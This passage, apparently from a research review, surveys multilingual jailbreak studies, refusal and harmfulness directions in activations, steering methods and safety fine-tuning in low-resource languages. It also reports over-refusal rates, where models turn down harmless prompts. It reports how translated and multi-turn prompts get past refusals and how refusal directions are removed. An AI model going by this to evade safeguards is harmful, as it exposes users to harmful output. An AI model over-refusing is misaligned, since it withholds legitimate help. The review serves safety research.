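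Marx and Dunaiski (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*. They sorted the answers of seven commercial models by hand. With single translated prompts, language clearly affected how many answers were irrelevant. Its effect on the share of harmful answers was not statistically significant, but they had only 47 prompts. In longer conversations designed to get around refusals, the harmful rate fell steadily from 73% in English through Afrikaans (69%), Swahili (62%) and Zulu (49%) to Xhosa (46%), with no peak in the middle. These conversations defeated the models' refusals even in English, so better comprehension mainly made the models more able to help. When native speakers replaced machine translation, the rates in Zulu and Xhosa rose by about 12 percentage points, so some of the apparent safety in those languages came from badly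 translated prompts.

A peak in the middle is therefore plausible for plain requests to a model that refuses reliably in English, but unlikely where refusals fail in English too. None of these studies measured one model's comprehension in enough languages to locate a peak. Any peak should matter less as models improve. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next in seven languages, including Urdu and Telugu. The models were about equally capable in all seven, and the language had little effect on how often attacks succeeded.

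### What a near-chance exam score means

Researchers often measure comprehension with translated exams. Aziz and colleagues report scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, for the three models in their safety experiments. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Swahili | Amharic | Sinhala | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
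| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 26.2% | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.9% | 23.1% | 27.7% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5% | 30.3% | 33.4% | 25.3% |

Gemma understands a good deal of Swahili, even though these scores make it look as if the models barely understand any of the four languages. Aziz and colleagues also found that Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful prompts in Swahili and only 1.0% of harmless ones, which it could not have done without that understanding.

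A translated exam tests knowledge and reasoning as well as language. A native Swahili speaker who has never studied law would have to guess at the law questions. Maths word problems need less outside knowledge, and because the model has to produce a number, guessing rarely works. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) gives Gemma's scores on such problems in three of the four languages. The table lists them beside Gemma's exam scores and refusals.

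| Language | Exam | Maths problems solved | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 28.9% | 69.8% | 86.2% | 1.0% | 85.2 |
| Amharic | 23.1% | 41.6% | 72.7% | 14.4% | 58.3 |
| Yoruba | 23.0% | 16.0% | 66.6% | 30.4% | 36.2 |

Gemma solved 75.9% of the maths problems in English and did nearly as well in Swahili. The exam scores don't show the large difference between Swahili and Yoruba. Selectivity falls in the same order as the maths scores, as expected if the comprehension explanation is right, but three languages are too few to establish a link.

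The wording of the exam prompt may also have lowered the scores. Ojo and colleagues tried five wordings per task and found that Gemma-2-9B was the most sensitive of their models to wording. With the best wording, it averaged 36% across 14 African languages on a different translated exam, compared with 70% in English.

Newer models vary just as much. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 68% in English, 20% in Swahili and 13% in Yoruba on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question. Qwen 3 32B solved 26.6% of the maths problems in Yoruba, while the newer Qwen 3.5 27B solved 74.6%. So a general finding that models barely understand Yoruba can become outdated after one new release.

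### Other measures of comprehension

Reading tests reduce the need for outside knowledge. In Belebele, which covers 122 languages, the model reads a short passage and answers a multiple-choice question about it. Gemma-2-9B scored 94% in English and averaged 49% in the African languages that Ojo and colleagues tested, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But a model can sometimes find the right option by matching names or numbers with the passage, and the test doesn't measure whether the model can write in the language or judge whether a request is harmful.

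Translation tests can distinguish how well a model reads a language from how well it writes it. Llama 3.1 70B scored 37.9 out of 100 when translating from African languages into English or French, and 25.1 in the other direction. This suggests that it reads these languages better than it writes them, although scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable. The scores measure how closely the wording matches a human translation, so a translation can score well even if it drops the word "not" and reverses the meaning, which is a serious mistake when judging intent.

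Tokenizer fertility measures something earlier in the process. Before a model reads a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = tokens ÷ words

Tokenizers usually have single tokens for common English words but split words from rarer languages into many pieces. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measured fertility, the average number of tokens per word, and found that one widely used tokenizer needed 1.22 for English, while most of the 11 tokenizers tested needed 6 to 10 for Amharic. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, instead divided the number of tokens in each translation by the number of words in the English original, so that languages would not look worse just because their words are long.

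| Language | Tokens per English word, Qwen2.5-7B | Tokens per English word, Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Hindi | 5.34 | 3.93 |
| Amharic | 5.16 | 8.06 |
| Telugu | 8.19 | 9.19 |

Models tend to do worse in languages with higher fertility. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared fertility with exam scores in 16 African languages, using ten models and five subjects. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, though only 12 of these relationships remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

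But languages with little text tend to have both high fertility and poorly trained models, so the correlation can't show that splitting words causes the problem. Splitting does not seem to be decisive, since Qwen2.5-7B splits Hindi about as finely as Amharic, yet Aziz and colleagues found that it refused 66.3% of harmful prompts in Hindi and 4.4% in Amharic. In Somali, Aya had the lowest refusal rate of Dahir's four models despite having the second-lowest fertility.

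The amount of web text in a language is the easiest measure to obtain and the least direct. It roughly tracks ability: among the languages Ojo and colleagues compared, models did best in Swahili, with 2.4 gigabytes of text, and worst in Wolof, with 5 megabytes. But it doesn't account for what a model can learn from related languages. Afrikaans and Swahili each make up 0.0095% of Common Crawl, yet in Marx and Dunaiski's longer conversations, the models behaved more as they did in English when the language was Afrikaans than when it was Swahili. This is likely because Afrikaans closely resembles Dutch, which has far more text.

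None of these measures tests whether a model can tell a harmful request from a harmless one on the same topic. That would be the most useful test for judging whether safety data can help.

### What added safety data should do

The five abilities lead to different predictions about safety data. Suppose developers add 1,000 well-written safety examples in a weak language. Half pair a harmful request with a refusal, and the rest pair a harmless request with a helpful answer. The developers then test the model on new prompts, including harmless ones that closely resemble the harmful ones.

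A thousand safety examples contain too little text to teach a model a language. If the model can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in that language, it can learn only how often to refuse, and its refusal rates on both should rise or fall together. If it can already recognise harmful requests, it only has to learn to refuse them, which should take much less data than learning the language.

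Refusal rates before training often can't show which kind of model the developers have. In Amharic, Qwen2.5-7B refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones. It may have been unable to read the prompts, or it may have recognised the harm without refusing. In Yoruba, it refused almost indiscriminately, rejecting 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones. *IndicSafe* (2026) notes that a model may refuse clearly harmless prompts because it follows instructions poorly or because its safety training went too far.

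The table gives predictions for four hypothetical models. If the comprehension explanation is right, real models in weak languages should behave like the one that cannot parse a request or the one that misses its intent. A steep rise in refusals of harmful requests, with little change in refusals of harmless ones, would count against that explanation.

| Hypothetical model | Refusals before training (harmful, harmless) | Predicted refusals of harmful prompts | Predicted refusals of harmless prompts |
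|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot parse the request | 5%, 5% | Little change, or a rise | Change by about the same amount |
| Gets the topic but not the intent | 20%, 5% | Rise | Rise on prompts that resemble harmful ones; stay low on unrelated prompts |
| Recognises harm but does not refuse | 5%, 5% | Rise steeply | Stay low, even on prompts that resemble harmful ones |
| Refuses indiscriminately | 90%, 90% | Stay high if the model recognises harm; otherwise fall | Fall |

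## Whether models recognise harmful requests in these languages

Refusal rates alone can't show whether a model recognises a harmful request, so researchers also look at its internal activity just before it answers. If that activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts, weak pretraining exposure has not stopped the model from recognising harm, which casts doubt on premise 3 of Shen and colleagues' argument.

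### The harmfulness direction

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B). At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation (3,584 numbers in this model). Researchers usually measure the last token's activation because it can contain information from the whole prompt.

To find the harmfulness direction, they run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model and average the activations of each set at one layer. If μ_H is the harmful average and μ_N the harmless one, the direction is

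*v* = (μ_H − μ_N) ÷ ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

where the bars stand for the length of the difference. Dividing by the length leaves an arrow of length 1 that points from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. A new prompt *x* with activation *h*(*x*) then gets a harmfulness score, which is its projection onto the arrow:

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

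Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a harmless average of (1, 2) and a harmful average of (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The harmless average scores 2.2 and the harmful average scores 7.2. A new prompt at (3, 5) scores 5.8, which is above the midpoint of 4.7 and so on the harmful side.

Researchers usually summarise how well such scores work with the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If harmful Amharic prompts scored between 3 and 4 and harmless ones between 0 and 1, the AUROC would be 1.0, but a model that refused only prompts above the English midpoint of 4.7 would refuse none of the harmful ones.

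The direction also reflects any other average difference between the two sets, such as length or topic. This causes much of the disagreement below.

### A shared direction and weak separation

Work on English had already shown that adding a direction of this kind to a model's activations makes it refuse even harmless requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether other languages share this direction. They built PolyRefuse, the set of translated prompts in 14 languages, computed a direction for each language, and found that the directions were roughly parallel. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B's activations reduced the share of harmful prompts it failed to refuse to 0% in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

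If the same direction controls refusal in every language, something else must explain why models refuse less in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attributed this to weak separation, meaning that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together inside the model in other languages than in English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's average distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. Scores run from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean clearer separation. The table shows these scores alongside the percentage of harmful prompts that each model did not refuse.

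| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: separation | Not refused | Qwen2.5-7B: separation | Not refused | Gemma-2-9B: separation | Not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.39 | 9.6% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.24 | 13.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.21 | 21.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.20 | 14.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.29 | 74.0% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

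Only Gemma's numbers fit the explanation, and even there a small difference in separation would have to account for a very large difference in refusals. Llama and Qwen separate harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet refuse far less often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a tight cluster, which raises the silhouette score even though the cluster sits close to the harmless one. That may be right, but then the score can't support their explanation for these two models.

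Ivanova found a clearer pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, which generally refused fewer harmful prompts in languages with lower separation. It failed to refuse 5% of harmful prompts in English (separation 0.36), 25% in Belarusian (0.17), 62% in Yoruba (0.09), 92% in Tajik (0.07) and 88% in Bashkir (0.05). Adding the English direction lowered the failure rate to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

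Ivanova measured all the languages at layer 30, which works best for English. But the Bashkir signal most resembled the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25. Some of the apparent weakness may therefore come from measuring at the wrong layer. Translation quality is another concern, especially in Bashkir, because Ivanova checked those prompts but is not a native speaker.

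### High scores without refusals

Aziz and colleagues tested the weak-separation explanation directly and concluded that weak separation is not the main problem. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Refusals of harmful prompts fell sharply in the low-resource tier.

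| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Not all of the missing refusals were harmful answers, since the judge also counted garbled and irrelevant text as a failure to refuse.

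They then computed one harmfulness direction per model from the ten high-resource languages combined and used it to score the prompts in the other 13, including Amharic and Khmer. The AUROC was still above 0.85 in most languages and well above 0.5 in the weakest ones. It was often high in the languages where the model rarely refused.

Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful prompts in English or French, as in the made-up Amharic example above. Adding the direction to Qwen's activations brought back many refusals, though low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues call this a failure of action, meaning that the model represents the harm but too weakly to trigger a refusal.

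If they are right, a few examples should be enough to correct the threshold. They tested this by choosing a separate threshold for each language. One or two harmful examples and the same number of harmless ones often improved the sorting of new prompts considerably. Two Amharic sentences cannot teach a model Amharic, so the model must already have been able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. As a control, they used the same examples to set a threshold along an arbitrary direction. Their best classifier beat this control in all three models, whatever the number of examples, so the improvement did not come from the threshold alone.

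### The calibrated gate

Aziz and colleagues turned this into a method for restoring refusals without retraining the model. A small classifier, the gate, reads the activation of each prompt and decides whether to intervene:

1. It projects the activation onto ten directions derived from the high-resource languages, which gives ten numbers instead of one.
2. A logistic regression, trained on high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones in the target language, combines the ten numbers into a score.
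3. If the score is above the threshold, the method adds the harmfulness direction to the activation, which pushes the model towards refusing. If the score is below it, the method removes the direction, which makes a needless refusal less likely.

The amount added is the same in every language. It is the gap between the upper quartile of scores for harmful prompts in the high-resource languages and the lower quartile of scores for harmless prompts.

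The table gives the average selectivity over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | No gate | Gate without target-language examples | Gate with 32 + 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With target-language examples, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. Two existing steering methods, given the same data, reached average selectivities of 33.6 and 6.8. Qwen and Gemma gained most of their improvement without any target-language examples. Llama got worse without them, so what it has learned about harm in these languages matches the high-resource languages less closely.

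Examples in one low-resource language also helped in others. For Gemma, a classifier calibrated on one of the six languages had an F1 score of 0.912 in that language and 0.908 in the other five, where 1.0 is perfect. For Llama, the score dropped from 0.804 in the calibration language to 0.628 in the others.

Aziz and colleagues also report that the gate did not lower the models' scores on translated exams. This is weak evidence because many of those scores were already close to chance and could not have fallen much.

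Some failures remained even with the gate, and they differed by model. The table shows outcomes per 100 harmful prompts in the low-resource languages, with Qwen in Amharic as a separate row.

| Model | Refused | Gate missed the harm, no refusal | Gate detected the harm, still no refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6 | 12.0 | 25.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.8 | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 25.9 | 26.2 |
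| Qwen2.5-7B, Amharic only | 32.2 | 15.7 | 52.1 |

Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures are gate errors, so better calibration could fix most of them. Two thirds of Qwen's occurred even though the gate had detected the harm and the method had pushed the model towards refusing.

### Qwen in Amharic, step by step

Without the gate, Qwen refused about 25 of the 572 harmful Amharic prompts and 27 of the 500 harmless ones. With the gate, the method read Qwen's activation for each prompt at layer 15. It classed 478 of the harmful prompts as harmful and added the direction. Qwen then refused 180 of those prompts and did not refuse the other 298. It also refused 4 of the 94 harmful prompts that the gate missed, for a total of 184 refusals (32.2%). Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 27 to 52, and selectivity rose from −1.0 to 21.8.

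The 478 detections suggest that Qwen's activations contain much more information about harm than its refusals show. They aren't conclusive, because this breakdown covers only harmful prompts and does not show how many harmless ones the gate also flagged.

The 298 prompts that Qwen still failed to refuse are harder to interpret. The fixed amount added by the gate may have been too small, or the direction learned from other languages may fit Amharic badly. One of these is more likely to be the reason than an inability to write a recognisable refusal to an Amharic request, which would make weak language ability the bottleneck at the last step. When Aziz and colleagues applied AdaSteer, the cruder method mentioned earlier, in its original form, Qwen refused 71.9% of the harmful Amharic prompts and 81.6% of the harmless ones, so it can evidently refuse in response to Amharic when steered strongly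 enough.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Balani and Panda replied within months. They reproduced the high AUROC in low-resource languages but argued that it supports a much weaker conclusion than the one Aziz and colleagues drew, because the harmless prompts were too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones.

An ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem about autumn, differs in almost every way from a request for help poisoning a dog, so a score based only on the word "poison" would rank the two correctly. But that score would also wrongly treat a dog owner's question about which poisons to lock away as harmful.

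Prompt length can help distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones when the two sets are easy to tell apart. Balani and Panda ranked prompts by token count alone and got an AUROC of 0.688 when the harmless prompts came from Alpaca. The AUROC was 0.534 when the harmless prompts came from XSTest, which contains safe prompts worded like unsafe ones, along with unsafe counterparts.

For Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, they trained a logistic regression on the model's activations for English prompts to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to nine other languages. They did this once with ordinary harmless prompts and once with harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the AUROC.

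| Language | Qwen, ordinary prompts | Qwen, look-alikes | Aya, ordinary prompts | Aya, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
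| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With look-alikes, the AUROC barely changes in French but falls almost to chance in Amharic, where Qwen's 95% confidence interval (0.496 to 0.601) includes the chance level of 0.5. Swahili and Telugu keep a useful but much weaker signal. Moving the threshold can't recover this loss, because the AUROC depends on how the scores are ranked, not on their level.

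A model that reacts to dangerous topics can gain a lot from a new threshold when the harmless test prompts are ordinary instructions. The gate's average selectivity of 54.5 would probably be lower on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because the gate would flag some of them too. Balani and Panda measured only activations, so the size of the drop is unknown.

### Translation, tokenizers and other causes

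Bad translation could produce the same pattern. Whether a prompt is really harmful or only a look-alike can depend on a single word, and Balani and Panda translated all 450 prompts with a small machine-translation model. To check the translations, they translated the prompts back into English and compared the results with the originals using chrF, which scores two texts from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters they share.

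Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all had chrF translation scores of about 68, yet Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Swahili and Mandarin also had similar scores (61.9 and 62.4), but AUROC fell by 0.204 in Swahili and 0.035 in Mandarin. So general translation quality does not explain the pattern, although it may contribute in Amharic, which had the lowest score (55.5). Across the nine languages, resource tier still predicted the fall after adjustment for chrF, with a partial correlation of about 0.7 in both models.

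But like other scores based on overlap in wording, chrF can miss the loss of the one word that made a request harmful. Native speakers would have to read the pairs to rule that out.

Tokenization may also contribute, since languages with more tokens per word tended to lose more. Once Balani and Panda adjusted for this as well, neither tokenization nor resource tier was a statistically significant predictor. Nine languages are too few to separate two causes that usually occur together. Hindi is again evidence against tokenization as the full explanation, since its AUROC in Qwen fell by only 0.069.

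The paper also describes the 200 harmful XSTest prompts as "safe requests" written to resemble unsafe ones. If that were true, the classifier would have learned to separate two kinds of safe prompt. The description is probably a mistake, because the published XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, the same counts as in the paper.

A more important limit is that the classifier learned only from English. Balani and Panda read Qwen's activations at layer 23 for look-alikes and layer 13 for ordinary prompts because those layers worked best in English. Ivanova found the signal for Bashkir and Tajik at different depths from the English signal, and the same could be true of Amharic. The AUROC of 0.561 shows that what the classifier learned from English does not work in Amharic, but Qwen might still distinguish the two kinds of prompt in some other way.

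Closely matched prompts can also cause failures in languages a model knows well. Balani and Panda cite work by Dominik Schwarz (2026), who wrote harmless prompts that matched harmful ones in topic and form. On these prompts, the AUROC of a direction like the one described above fell from over 0.99 to between 0.59 and 0.69 in three model families, with no change of language. A low AUROC on hard prompts therefore doesn't prove that a model can't read them. The evidence for a language effect is that the same XSTest prompts are easy in English and French but hard in Swahili and Amharic.

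### Learning from each language separately

*Minionese* avoids relying on English. Ifebi and colleagues wrote a harmless version of each of 385 harmful prompts, keeping its structure and length. For example, a request for a letter that incites violence became a request for a letter that encourages peace. They translated the pairs into 17 languages and trained a separate classifier on the activations in each language, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

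The AUROC was at least 0.85 in their top three tiers, which extend down to Hindi and Swahili. Yet in Swahili, Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the harmful prompts and Aya failed to refuse 95%. This is consistent with Aziz and colleagues' account, in which the activations contain a signal that is too weak to trigger a refusal.

In the lowest tier, the AUROC approached 0.5, or chance, in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu, and harmful and harmless prompts in Guaraní hardly formed separate groups at any layer. A classifier trained on Yoruba activations can work even if the model represents harmfulness differently in Yoruba and English. Its failure is therefore better evidence that the model doesn't recognise harmful Yoruba requests than the failure of a classifier trained on English activations.

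This is still hard to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who found accuracy well above chance for Yoruba in two of the same models. They measured at layer 10 of 32 in Llama and layer 15 of 28 in Qwen, so the information may exist in the middle of the network and fade before the model answers. Or the paired prompts may be harder, because little else distinguishes the two prompts in a pair if words like "inciting" and "encouraging" are poorly translated. Most Minionese pairs are easier than XSTest's in one respect, though, because their key words differ in tone. A model could do well on them without understanding why a question about poison is sometimes innocent.

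Ifebi and colleagues also sorted each language and layer by type of failure. Most were mixed, meaning that the harm signal and the refusal signal were both weak. They found no case where the harm signal was strong but refusal failed. These failures are therefore less clear-cut than those of a model that detects harm and answers anyway, although the sorting depends on a cut-off that the paper does not justify.

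### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results, for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Its harmful prompts are better than those in most of these studies because native speakers corrected the machine translations and also rewrote the prompts to suit local culture.

They computed the difference between the average harmful and the average safe prompt in English (*r*_en) and did the same in each African language (*r*_L). Then they measured how much of the English difference the other language retains:

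retained share = 100 × (*r*_en · *r*_L) ÷ (*r*_en · *r*_en)

If the two differences are identical, the result is 100%. If they are at right angles, it is 0%. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the translated prompts gave these results:

| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
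| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |

The culturally adapted prompts gave similar numbers. Oppong and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that English safety training does not transfer to these languages.

A low score on this measure doesn't show that a model fails to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the two-number example, the English difference was (3, 4). A language with a difference of (4, −3) would retain 0% of it even if its harmful and harmless prompts were perfectly separated.

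The safe prompts are a bigger problem, because their source varied by language. The English ones came from a collection of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a corpus of translated sentences, and the others from general instruction data. The difference measured in Twi therefore reflects the prompts' sources as well as their harmfulness. Directions computed from mismatched sets could diverge even in a model that understood Twi perfectly. Wang and colleagues used translations of the same harmful and harmless prompts in every language and found roughly parallel directions. A run in French with equally mismatched safe prompts would have shown how much of the loss comes from the method, but the study that tested Twi did not include one.

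The same flaw also affects the paper's finding that literal and culturally adapted prompts give nearly the same direction within a language (cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means identical). Both calculations subtract the same average of safe prompts, which makes the two directions more similar.

Oppong and colleagues also check the models' behaviour by estimating how likely they are to produce one of a list of standard refusal phrases. In Swahili the probability was about 0.2%. But Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili prompts and Qwen 22.9%, so the list probably misses most of the ways models refuse.

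The paper's clearest example of a model that understands a request and complies is a Mistral answer in Swahili. The main text states that the model plainly understood the language and the intent, but according to the comment printed with the answer, Mistral failed to understand the literal version of the prompt and had only a limited understanding of the adapted one.

### Asking the model what the request means

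*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested recognition more directly, without needing access to activations, by having models summarise in English the goal of each harmful request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals when the requests were in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The study's other groups of models recovered between 60.1% and 94.7% in those languages.

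Poor comprehension is a fairly convincing explanation for why small models like those in the activation studies comply with harmful requests. They usually can't state what the person wants, even if their activations mark the prompt as dangerous. More capable models usually can, so poor comprehension is a much less convincing explanation when they comply with a request whose goal they could have summarised.

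A model can also understand the goal of a request but misjudge how to respond. In *AfriGuard*, Azime and colleagues tested whether models understand what a safe response would be in ten African languages and English. The models scored below 60% F1.

### What the studies agree on

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what each study compared.

| Study | Harmless prompts | What the measurement learned from | Result in weak languages |
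|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Ordinary instructions | Ten high-resource languages | AUROC mostly above 0.85 |
| Balani and Panda | Ordinary instructions | English | AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Balani and Panda | Look-alikes | English | AUROC of 0.55 to 0.80 |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Harmful prompts rewritten to be harmless | Each language separately | AUROC of at least 0.85 in Swahili; near 0.5 in late layers in Yoruba and Zulu |
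| Oppong and colleagues | Different sources in different languages | English, compared with each language | Less than 10% of the English difference, except Swahili in Llama |

Both studies that used ordinary harmless prompts found that models separate harmful requests from them well, even in Amharic. This is enough to reject the strongest version of premise 3, that a model with little exposure to a language can't recognise harm in it at all. A weaker version remains plausible. These models often recognise that a request involves a dangerous topic, but they are much worse at telling whether the person means harm, and the gap grows as the model's grasp of the language weakens. Of the four hypothetical models, Qwen in Swahili looks most like the one that recognises the topic but not the intent. In Amharic, it may not reliably recognise even the topic.

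Two disagreements remain after allowing for differences in method. Yoruba looks readable in one study and close to unreadable in another, perhaps because the studies used different layers, but that is only a guess. It is also unclear whether the distinction between harmful prompts and look-alikes is absent in Amharic or stored differently from English. An experiment could settle the second point by combining the stronger parts of these designs, with native speakers writing both kinds of prompt in Amharic and the classifier trained on Amharic activations at every layer. None of these studies did both.

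Training can improve weak separation. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, presented at ICML 2026, found that harmful prompts lie closer to harmless ones in a model's internal representations in low-resource languages than in English, and that the size of this gap between languages correlates strongly with attack success. It proposes a training method that uses the gap for each example as a signal, so that the model learns to separate prompts in the other language as it does in English. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this cut attack success in low-resource languages to near zero, and often to zero, while general performance across languages stayed strong.

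That result weakens the claim that the remedy lies in pretraining, because the method works on models that have already been pretrained. But attack success measures only responses to harmful prompts, so these figures do not show whether the trained models still answer harmless prompts that resemble them.

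## What happens when safety data is added in weak languages

Shen and colleagues start from two premises, that the same safety data reduces harm less in low-resource languages and that neither the amount nor the quality of the data explains the difference. Both premises rest on one model from 2023 and one set of machine translations. Newer models trained on more carefully made data have improved far more, even in Amharic and Yoruba, but some also refuse many more harmless prompts.

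### Languages the model already understands

Safety data works well outside English when the model knows the language. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024) showed this early on with Aya 23 8B. Native speakers wrote about 900 harmful prompts per language, and a larger model rephrased some of them to produce enough training examples. When safety data made up 15% of the training mix, fine-tuning cut harmful answers by 56.6%, and fine-tuning followed by DPO cut them by 54.7%. Aya 23 covers all six training languages (English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic), so the experiment could not test whether poor comprehension makes safety data less effective.

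Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore with influences from Chinese, Malay and Tamil, is a more useful comparison. It has little safety data, but a model that knows English can follow much of it. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) started from SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages but not explicitly made safe. They turned real posts from Singaporean forums into prompts and had GPT-4o write refusals for the unsafe ones. Each training run used 25,000 examples, half unsafe and half harmless.

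The study compared DPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. DPO needs both a good and a bad answer to each prompt, so it could not use the harmless prompts, which had only a good answer.

| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 0.2% | 9.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.5% | 1.2% | 97.3 |
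| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 99.6% | 1.0% | 98.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 99.3% | 30.6% | 68.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 99.4% | 24.0% | 75.4 |
| DPO alone | 92.7% | 69.4% | 23.3 |

Fine-tuning alone nearly solved the problem, as the comprehension explanation predicts for a language variety the model understands but was never trained to handle safely.

Leaving the harmless prompts out of the last stage raised over-refusal from 1.0% to 30.6%, even though the model could follow Singlish. A rise in over-refusal may therefore mean only that a model has seen too few examples of when to answer, not that it can't read the prompts.

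The abstract reports that toxicity fell by 99%, but in the results it fell from 50.5% of answers to 8.7%, or by about 83%. Even the 8.7% is probably too high. The model refused 99.6% of the unsafe prompts, so nearly all the answers that the toxicity detector flagged must also have counted as refusals.

### Equal data in twelve European languages

Testing premise 1 directly requires the same amount of good data in stronger and weaker languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built such a dataset, RefusEU, with 2,889 training prompts in each of 12 European languages. They call six of these languages low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian), though all six have far more text than Yoruba.

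The researchers started from versions of Llama 3.1 in which other developers had disabled refusals by removing the refusal direction, so both groups of languages began with almost the same attack success rate. The table gives the average rates before and after DPO.

| Training languages | 8B model, high-resource | 8B model, low-resource | 70B model, high-resource | 70B model, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
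| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
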